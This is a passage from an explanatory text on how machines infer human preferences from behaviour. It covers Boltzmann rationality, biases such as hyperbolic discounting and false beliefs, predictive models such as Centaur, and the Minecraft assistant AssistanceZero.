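For example, suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on the way to its goal and the person switches it off. The robot considers two utility functions. Carrying on is worth −2 if the person cares about the rug and 1 if not. Stopping is worth 0 either way. The prior probability that the person cares about the rug is 0.3, and $\beta$ is 1.

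- A person who cares would press the switch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88.
- A person who doesn't care would press it with probability $1/(1 + e^{1})$, or 0.27.
- By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person cares rises from 0.30 to 0.58. With $\beta = 3$ it would rise to 0.90.

Doing nothing is also a choice in this model. If the person lets the robot continue, the probability that they care falls to 0.07. But that conclusion is only sound if the person was watching. Someone in another room couldn't have pressed the switch, yet the robot would take their absence as approval. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot often can't observe the person's options and may assume the wrong set.

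If the model includes the right set of alternatives, the robot can learn from what the person did not do. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Because the model includes that alternative command, the robot can infer that it should go somewhere.

To combine several kinds of feedback, the robot multiplies their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind. This assumes the pieces of feedback are independent once the utility function is fixed. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the framework, including its treatment of the off switch. *MAVRL* (2026), which also learns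 from several kinds of feedback, uses Boltzmann models for demonstrations and comparisons. For stops, it instead simulates a person who becomes more likely to stop the robot as regret over the robot's behaviour accumulates.

### The duplicate-option fault

Suppose a person can reach a goal by three nearly identical routes on the left or by one route on the right, and all four are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each route a probability of 25%, so it predicts that the person goes left 75% of the time. If the three left-hand routes were counted as one option, it would predict 50%. Changing $\beta$ doesn't remove this difference, because $\beta$ has no effect when the values are equal.

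The fault comes from Luce's axiom, and the economist Gérard Debreu pointed it out in 1960. McFadden illustrates it with a choice between a pony and a bicycle. If people are evenly split, adding a second bicycle in another colour should leave about half of them choosing the pony, but the formula predicts that a third will.

Maximum causal entropy has the same problem. At $\beta = 1$, a junction leading to one route worth 1 has a soft value of 1, while a junction leading to three copies of that route has a soft value of $1 + \log 3$. The model therefore predicts that a driver will choose the second junction 75% of the time.

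*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains how this distorts what a robot learns. The robot learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other good paths, because the formula gives that demonstration a low probability, and too much from one with few neighbours.

Their repair divides each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$Q(\xi \mid U) \propto \frac{\exp(U(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

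Here $\xi$ is a path, and $s$ is a similarity score that falls as the features of two paths become more different. If the three left-hand routes are identical, the model divides each one's weight by three, so together they count as one option and the prediction returns to 50%.

Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 people, who each chose a path around an obstacle in a mirror image of the example above. With one good path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. A separate group of 37 people saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, and the repaired model predicted 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from what people did, but with 37 people the test could easily have missed a moderate error in the repaired model's prediction. The task was very simple, as the researchers acknowledge.

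The evidence that the repair improves learning is weaker. In simulation, each model recovered the reward function better when the simulated people followed that same model, so the benefit depends on how real people behave. The researchers also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The true rewards were unknown, so they measured how consistent the robot's inferences were when a demonstration was compared with different random samples of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the repaired model gave more consistent inferences with samples of up to 100 paths, and the two models were about equal with 300 or more. When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once, the repaired model was less consistent. The repair also requires the designer to choose the features that define similarity.

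Written text has many near-duplicates too. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example that adding "feline" to a choice between "cat" and "dog" shouldn't make people less likely to choose "dog". Language-model training mostly uses the two-option version of the formula, the Bradley-Terry model, and pools comparisons from many people. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding near-copies of an answer can significantly change the rewards that the standard method learns. The method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the dataset, and copies change the mix of answers in that average. Their solution gives less weight to answers that resemble others, and they proved it is robust to near-copies.

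### Why the model remains the default

The Boltzmann formula is easy to compute for any number of options. Thurstone's model, which uses bell-shaped fluctuations, has no formula that is as easy to compute, and in 1976 McFadden judged it impractical for more than four options. The Boltzmann formula also gives every action some probability, so one odd action can't rule out the true utility function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) says the Boltzmann model misses some nuances of human decisions, but uses it because it captures people's tendency to make more mistakes when options are close in value. A later section covers theorems on how well the model works when people's behaviour departs from it.

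Some recent alternatives keep the formula but change its inputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets $\beta$ for each comparison according to how reliable that piece of feedback is likely to be, so that the machine learns less from judgements that a bias has probably affected. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what they like and chooses noisily according to their current estimate of the rewards. This estimate approaches the truth over time, but early on the person can regularly choose the wrong thing.

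Given the true utilities and a positive $\beta$, the standard formula always gives the best action the highest probability. It therefore implies that a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit prefers smoking. Lowering $\beta$ weakens that conclusion but can't reverse it, because the person's mistakes all go in the same direction.

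## Models of bias, false belief and limited foresight

To learn from someone like the smoker, the designer has to describe the error itself inside the rationality model. Call the description $b$. It might be a false belief, a strong pull towards immediate rewards, or a limit on how many steps ahead the person plans. The rationality model becomes $Q(a \mid U, b)$. Because the machine doesn't know $b$ either, it puts a prior on $b$ and infers it together with the utility function:

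$$Q(U, b \mid a) = \frac{Q(U)\,Q(b)\,Q(a \mid U, b)}{\sum_{U', b'} Q(U')\,Q(b')\,Q(a \mid U', b')}$$

Summing this posterior over $b$ gives the probability of each utility function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did this for the amount of noise in a person's choices, and Evans and colleagues for noise, beliefs and impatience together.

### False beliefs

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A machine that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

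Suppose instead that the machine starts with even odds on whether the person wants a coffee or a walk, and even odds on whether they know that the café is closed. Someone who wants coffee and thinks the café is open goes there with probability 0.8. Someone who wants coffee and knows it is closed goes with probability 0.05. Someone who wants a walk happens to go that way with probability 0.2, whatever they know. When the machine sees the person walk to the café, its posterior is:

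| | Thought it was open | Knew it was closed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a coffee | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Wants a walk | 0.16 | 0.16 |

One walk raises the probability of wanting coffee from 0.50 to 0.68, and the probability of a false belief from 0.50 to 0.80. The two conclusions depend on each other. If the machine later learns that the person had read the closing notice, only the right-hand column remains, and the probability of wanting coffee falls to 0.20. A machine that assumed full knowledge would have given 0.20 after the same walk.

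Some gaps in a person's knowledge don't fit this scheme. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. A model of beliefs can't easily represent that people forget some strings of characters and remember others, so the machine might infer that the person intends to reset their passwords repeatedly.

### When the person knows more than the machine

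The opposite problem arises when the person acted on information the machine never received. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the medical records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors chose wrongly.

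The method assumes that the doctors were close to optimal and estimates how much hidden information this would require. It first fits one reward function to the recorded data and holds it fixed. It then adjusts the rewards separately for each patient, using the smallest adjustments that make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much information might be missing from the data.

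In simulated navigation tasks where the researchers knew what they had hidden, the measure gave sensible values. It was 1.2 and 1.1 in two tasks that each hid one yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 in a task that hid two. The researchers also tested it on real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. With 14 clinical variables and the time as inputs, the ordinary method matched 63% of the clinicians' decisions and the adjusted one matched 89%, with an average adjustment of 5.6. With only the time as input, the ordinary method matched 55% and the adjusted one 90%, with an average adjustment of 13.7.

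The higher accuracy is not itself evidence that the hidden information exists, because the method fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then explains. A large enough adjustment could make any sequence of treatments look optimal. Benac and colleagues say the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

### Time inconsistency

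People often choose a small reward now over a larger one later, and yet prefer the larger one when both are far away. Hyperbolic discounting represents this by giving a reward $R$ that arrives after a delay $D$ the value

$$V = \frac{R}{1 + kD}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, 10 now is worth 10, while 15 in three days is worth 15/4, or 3.75, so the person takes the 10. If the same choice is ten days away, the 10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/14, or 1.07, so the person plans to wait for the 15. The preference flips when the earlier reward is five days away.

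Exponential discounting, which most IRL assumes, multiplies a reward's value by the same factor $\gamma$ for each day of delay. A reward of 15 that arrives three days after a reward of 10 is therefore worth $1.5\gamma^3$ times as much, however far off both are, so the preference between them never reverses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites proofs that no other form of discounting has this consistency, and experiments in which people reverse their preferences.

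They give the example of someone thinking of joining a gym. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising at the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a utility of 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise.

A person's initial choice depends on whether they foresee that their priorities will change. A "naive" planner assumes that their later self will share their present priorities, so they join a gym and never exercise. A "sophisticated" planner predicts the change of mind and doesn't join. The designer has to include both types because their recorded behaviour differs.

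Evans and colleagues considered a person who can eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. A naive planner sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop. In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise. The joint model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

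The researchers asked 50 people about the same three trips, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. That is close to 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result doesn't show that most people would agree. The person in the example was also fictional, so there was no true preference to check against. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement.

Bayesian inference is somewhat less likely to attribute every lapse to temptation. A naive planner will head for the café and then give in only if they value the café more than the doughnuts, but not much more. Few utility functions fit that description, so temptation is a less probable explanation before any other evidence is considered. Judges who knew nothing else about the person offered temptation less often than a false belief (not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open) or a plain preference for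 the second shop. The model also ranked temptation below both.

### Alice and the deadline

Steinhardt and Evans simulated how a machine would interpret procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it costs her 1, and finishing earns her a reward $R$, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She puts it off for eight days and writes it on the ninth. The machine is given the cost and tries to infer $R$.

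Hyperbolic discounting can produce this behaviour in someone who cares about the paper. For example, suppose $R$ is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work, $k = 1$, and Alice is a naive planner. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She therefore puts the work off every day until the last, when she does it because her only alternative is to get nothing.

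The researchers compared two models. The "Optimal" model assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength.

After Alice had put off the paper for six days, the Optimal model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it, with $R$ too small to justify the work of writing it. When she wrote it on day nine, the estimate of $R$ jumped back to roughly where it had started. An optimal person without noise would write the paper on the first day or never, so the model could only explain her choices as more or less random, and random choices reveal almost nothing about what someone wants. The Possibly Discounting model never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the models would grow with a longer deadline.

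A machine using the Optimal model might have cancelled the paper on day six. But Alice is imaginary, so the simulation shows only that the two models lead to very different interpretations of the same delay, not that real procrastinators discount hyperbolically.

### Planning depth

People also fail to look far enough ahead. Suppose someone considering the gym doesn't discount future rewards but adds them up only a few actions ahead. If they look one or two actions ahead, they count only the rewards of −1 and −16, and go home. If they look three ahead, they also count the reward of 30, and join. The number of actions they look ahead is their planning depth.

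Planning depth also changes with the situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people plan less far ahead under time pressure and stop exploring a line of action when it starts with a large loss. Its method trains several policies that share one reward function. Each policy adds up rewards for a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A separate network gives each depth a probability that depends on the current state.

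They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. These are the percentages of actions that each model predicted correctly in episodes it had not seen:

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, no limit on depth | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
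| Mix of depths, varying by state | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Using one fixed depth accounted for most of the improvement over the standard method in the road-crossing task, while letting the depth vary by state contributed more in the highway task. In both tasks, behaviour cloning, which infers no rewards, still gave the best predictions.

The better model of foresight barely changed the inferred rewards. The correlation between the new method's rewards and the standard method's was about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 between two runs of the same method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the experiment can't show which method was more accurate.

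Kim and colleagues also checked whether the inferred depth reflects something real about each person. Participants whose depth varied less while crossing the road reported more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' scores. On the highway, impulsive participants changed their depth more when they came near another car. However, this measure of change was only weakly reproducible between training runs.

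### People who are still learning

All these models assume that the person's errors stay the same while the machine observes them. But someone who is new to a task, or trying out different kinds of film, changes as they go. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) showed in simulation that these changes can help reveal what the person prefers. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which produces an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know it will tend to repeat an action that produced an apple if they prefer apples, and to switch if they prefer bananas.

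The machine benefits only if it models the person as learning. Giles and Chan ran a larger simulation with 25 candidate reward functions, each with a prior of 4%. When the machine modelled a learner as having a fixed policy, the probability it assigned to the true reward function was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Modelling a person with a fixed policy as a learner was about as bad. When the machine modelled a learner as learning but used the wrong details of the learning rule, it still did well in most cases.

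More recently, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proved what a machine can and can't infer from two kinds of learner. The first is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. The machine can find this learner's favourite option by copying their latest choice, but it can't be sure of learning anything else. For example, a viewer who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or may like every genre equally, and the machine can't tell which, however long it observes them.

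The second is the noisily rational learner from the previous section. This person still sometimes chooses options they like less, and how often they choose each option shows how much they like it. The machine counts the choices and applies the Boltzmann formula in reverse. If $\beta$ is 1 and a viewer has watched 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, the machine estimates that a thriller is worth log 2, or 0.69, more than a comedy and log 6, or 1.79, more than a documentary. The viewer's early experiments distort the count, but later choices gradually outweigh them. The paper proves a bound on the total error, and if the viewer learns fast enough, the machine's average error shrinks towards zero.

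This guarantee requires the machine to know $\beta$ and the viewer to have tried every option at least once. The bound is loose for options that the viewer rarely picks. It remains an open conjecture that some algorithm can match the learner's noisy policy itself with a similar guarantee.

### What each added bias costs

A false belief changes the world that the person plans for, discounting changes the weight of later rewards, and limited planning depth cuts off the sum of rewards. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the word "bias" covers many kinds of mathematical object and that no single way of modelling it seems universal. The designer therefore has to add each error to the model separately, and each one adds unknowns that could explain behaviour the utility function could also explain.

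The simulation of Alice avoided part of this problem by fixing the disutility of the work at 1 every day. In reality it varies, and a person with no bias may wait for a quieter day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked what an observer can learn when the disutility or benefit of doing a task changes at random from day to day and only the person sees it. In their model, the person discounts the future exponentially and also multiplies everything after today by a present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias.

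They proved that the timing alone gives no information about the factor. In their model, someone who hasn't yet done the task becomes more likely to do it as the deadline approaches, whether or not they are biased. For any such pattern and any value of the factor, some distribution of costs and benefits reproduces the pattern exactly. The proof covers people who foresee their own bias fully or not at all. In one example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has no bias, and the other has a factor of 0.8 and slightly different costs. On any given day, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point.

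An observer can still get a number by assuming a shape for the distribution, but the assumption then largely determines the result. In another example, Heidhues and Strack took a person with no bias and gave the observer the exact probability of finishing on each of five days, together with the true mean and spread of the payoffs. The true distribution was uniform. These are the present-bias factors that the observer would estimate under other assumptions:

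| Assumed distribution | Estimated factor (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

The extreme value distribution, which does worst here, is the Gumbel distribution that underlies the Boltzmann formula. Chebolu and Dayan likewise found in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* (2024) that delay is not always a mistake.

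Other kinds of data can help. Heidhues and Strack considered an observer who also learns each day how much the person would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. In their example, five days of these answers still gave no useful information about the bias, but twenty days were enough to estimate it closely if the observer already knew the person's long-run discount rate.

Knowing a person's bias exactly may not be enough to infer their rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that if a person discounts in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to determine the optimal policy. This holds even if the machine knows the form of discounting and has unlimited data from one environment.

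Rawat and Rust illustrate the general difficulty with a problem that has 10 states and three actions. A person's complete policy consists of 20 independent numbers, but by their count, the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to add up to 321 unknowns. Learning the biases from data instead of specifying them by hand adds even more unknowns. A later section discusses this problem.

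Economists fix some of the unknowns in advance so that they can infer the others from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, by assuming that the server wants to win the game and restricting the form the beliefs could take. A system designed to learn what someone wants can't fix the reward in this way, so its assumptions about beliefs and biases have to come from somewhere else.

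## Models that predict what people actually do

A predictive model, $P(a)$, avoids those assumptions by leaving utilities out. The designer fits it to records of what people did. Behaviour cloning works this way, and it gave the best predictions in the road-crossing and overtaking experiments.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the log loss. For each choice, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, and researchers average it over all the choices. Lower is better. If a person takes coffee on 90% of mornings, different forecasts have these average losses:

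| Forecast probability of coffee | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.47 |

The last three forecasts all rate coffee as more likely than tea, so they would tie if we only counted correct guesses. The log loss separates them, and here it penalises the overconfident 99% more than the cautious 80%. It is lowest when the forecast matches the true frequency, but even then it isn't zero, because nothing in the record shows which mornings will be tea mornings. Researchers call this best achievable score the noise ceiling.

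A flexible model can memorise the choices used to fit it, so researchers score it on choices they held back. Predicting the choices of new people in a familiar task is harder than predicting further choices by the same people, and predicting behaviour in a new task is harder still.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) applies this approach to a large part of experimental psychology. It introduces Psych-101, a dataset of written transcripts of 60,092 people making about 10.7 million choices in 160 experiments. Many of the experiments involve repeated choices between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

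To create Centaur, the researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the key presses. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an added set equal to 0.15% of the total, without specifying a utility function.

They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, and also tried it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. For comparison they used Llama without the fine-tuning and a collection of specialised models from psychology, each designed for one type of task. These are the average log losses:

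| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44, and one that always gave it 57% would have a loss of 0.56. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models did in every experiment but one.

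Some of those specialised models closely resemble the rationality models in earlier sections. The one for slot machines updates an estimate of each machine's value after every payout and then applies the Boltzmann formula. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models, because psychologists usually fit such a model to one person and test it on that person's later choices, whereas here it had to predict the choices of people it had not been fitted to.

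### The criticisms of Centaur

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish between predicting a person's next choice and simulating a whole series of choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and they swap after 50 plays. A model that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, because it is given each real choice before predicting the next and goes wrong only around the swap. If the same model has to simulate the whole series, building on its own choices, it never changes machines.

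Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It was better than Llama at predicting individual choices in the task, which came from a standard learning model rather than people. But when it ran on its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The researchers found a similar failure with human data, in a task where people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the specialised model did, but its own simulated choices didn't show this extra exploration.

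Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. They compared total earnings and a fitted measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the better machine was chosen at each point in the game. Namazova and colleagues' result is a concern for planning, because looking several steps ahead means feeding the model its own forecasts.

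Other critics examined what information Centaur uses. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, and attributed much of its advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always output the letter J. In all four, Centaur still predicted participants' actual choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions. But the transcripts showed participants pressing other keys, so discounting the new instruction would make predictions more accurate. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

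Centaur's authors did not answer questions from Live Science about this critique before the outlet published its article. The most detailed answer so far comes from an independent team. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

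- Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of it.
- When generic phrases such as "a shape" also replaced what participants saw and what outcomes they got, the models did slightly worse than guessing.
- With little more than the history of choices, they did worse still.

So earlier choices alone don't explain the models' accuracy across these experiments, although Oh and Gobet confirmed that those choices explain much of it in the two tasks Xie and Zhu had examined. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model with no useful information could match random guessing by giving every option the same probability, so a score below that suggests that altering the transcripts harmed the predictions in some way beyond removing information.

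Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025), reporting on the dispute for *Science*, mentions that it recalls far too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Leaving out cognition would not be a defect in a predictive model used on familiar tasks, because $P(a)$ only has to give the right probabilities, but it becomes one when the model has to predict behaviour in conditions unlike those in its data.

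### Smaller models and newer data

Oh and Gobet's results also show how much the accuracy of their models depends on familiar conditions. On new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. The eight models in their main comparison had losses between 0.51 and 0.54. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the losses of the same models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on Psych-101.

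The outside experiments came from Psych-201, a successor dataset with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) and used it to test ordinary language models. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which have been trained further to be useful assistants. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison.

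The differences are small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But they are growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They also cite previous findings that human-like biases in early language models tended to give way to more rational behaviour in later ones. A designer who asks a current chatbot to predict what people will do may therefore get predictions that overestimate how well people reason.

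Adding details about the person to the transcripts, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, didn't help. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Fine-tuning on behaviour helped more, improving Centaur by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data. This is compatible with Oh and Gobet's result, because a model can improve with fine-tuning and still perform worse than one that started from a different base.

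Newer models are trained on other kinds of behaviour. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for behavioural prediction, evaluates Centaur alongside Socrates, which its developers fine-tuned on social-science surveys, and OSim-8B, whose training data include conversation and role-play.

### Predicting a partner in Minecraft

Psych-101 records people doing experiments rather than working with an assistant. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant, has to predict a person's actions while working alongside them. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. The assistant's neural network uses the history of the game to estimate which block belongs at each location in the finished house and how likely the person is to take each possible action next. The block estimates play the role of the posterior over utilities, and the action probabilities form a predictive model of the person.

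The assistant chooses each move by simulating possible futures. In each one, it tries an action, draws the person's response from the predictive model, scores the result using its current estimate of the house, and repeats these steps from there. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned what to do directly from rewards. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house itself, while the best version of the standard algorithm built 7%.

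The network learned by playing with a simulated person, so the researchers had to build one first. They compared eight versions, of three types:

- Two used reinforcement learning to build a given house as well as possible. One of these, trained with an algorithm called PPO, approximates noisy rationality.
- Three used behaviour cloning on recordings of five people, who built houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions an experienced player helped.
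- Three used a method called piKL, which combines a cloned policy with a search through future moves. It looks for moves that make progress on the house but favours the ones a person would be likely to make.

This table shows both reinforcement learning models and the versions of the other two models that used all 18 sessions. The log loss is for people building alone.

| Simulated person | Log loss per action | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
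|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models that assumed near-optimal building were much too fast and predicted individual actions very badly. Behaviour cloning predicted the next action best, but when it played by itself, small errors accumulated and it fell far behind real people. Namazova and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Centaur. The piKL model was slightly worse at predicting single actions but much closer to people's pace. Assistants trained with piKL models also tended to work best with the other simulated people, so the researchers chose the one in the table.

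All eight simulated people take the blueprint as an input, so they are versions of the rationality model, $Q(a \mid U)$. The researchers could fit this model directly to behaviour because they had assigned the houses and knew what each player was trying to build. Outside a game, a designer rarely knows what people are trying to do.

They then tested the assistant with 16 real people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break several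 others. The study is small, but it shows that a simulated person based on recordings of only five people can be good enough to train an assistant that helps other people.

### Ninety-nine dull days

A model can predict behaviour accurately and be badly wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the person's real goal could predict all 100, but small errors elsewhere, for example in how it represents the link between the work and the goal, could bring its accuracy below 99%.

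Using log loss doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the "enjoys dull work" model gives dull work a probability of 99% every day. Its total loss over the 100 days is 5.6, of which 4.6 comes from the last day. The model with the right goal has a lower total loss, 5.1, if it gives the person's actual action a probability of 95% each day, but a higher one, 6.2, if it gives 94%. A researcher who chose between the models by log loss could therefore choose the wrong goal because the right model's daily probabilities were one percentage point lower.

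The right explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the best predictor of it in practice. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the right explanation to predict best, because it should also predict finer details, such as which parts of the task the person takes most care over. But they give a counterexample from language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, but models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built around trees.

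The mistake becomes visible if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person takes it while the "enjoys dull work" model predicts another day of dull work. But existing records may not include such moments. Steinhardt and Evans note that online services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, and that their longer records leave out what happens offline. A service might record a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job that followed. Psych-101 has a related gap, because it doesn't follow individuals across experiments.

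More varied records would expose some of these mistakes, but not all. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that this person values smoking predicts this behaviour, but it may still be false. A later section covers a proof that even perfect prediction of behaviour does not determine a person's values.

### Predicting responses to the machine

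A machine that plans around a person needs to predict how the person will respond to each action it might take. If $m$ is the machine's action and $a$ is the person's, it needs $P(a \mid m)$, but data recorded before the machine was introduced contains no examples of $m$.

Records of other people's actions are an imperfect substitute. Suppose a colleague sometimes brings the coffee drinker a cup of tea, and the coffee drinker accepts it nine times out of ten. If the colleague brings tea only when the coffee drinker has a cold, the record is weak evidence of what would happen if a machine brought tea every morning, because it mixes the effect of being offered tea with the colleague's reasons for offering it.

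The Minecraft recordings give a rough idea of how much this matters in one task. On sessions where people had a helper, a behaviour-cloning model fitted only to people building alone had a log loss of 2.15, compared with 2.06 for one fitted to sessions with a helper. The difference is small, but the helper in those sessions was a skilled human. An AI assistant may do things that no human helper did, and people may respond to them differently.

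Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved how little an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour in new conditions from a record of its past behaviour. Their theorems are about AI agents, and their assumptions make prediction easier than it would be with people. They assume that the agent always picks the action with the best expected result according to its internal model of the world, that this model is accurate for the conditions in which the agent was observed, and that the observer can see how well each outcome scores.

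Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In the observed population, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B works for half. The system then moves to a population where everyone takes a second drug that produces this same blood pressure. An observer can work out how far the system might favour A over B:

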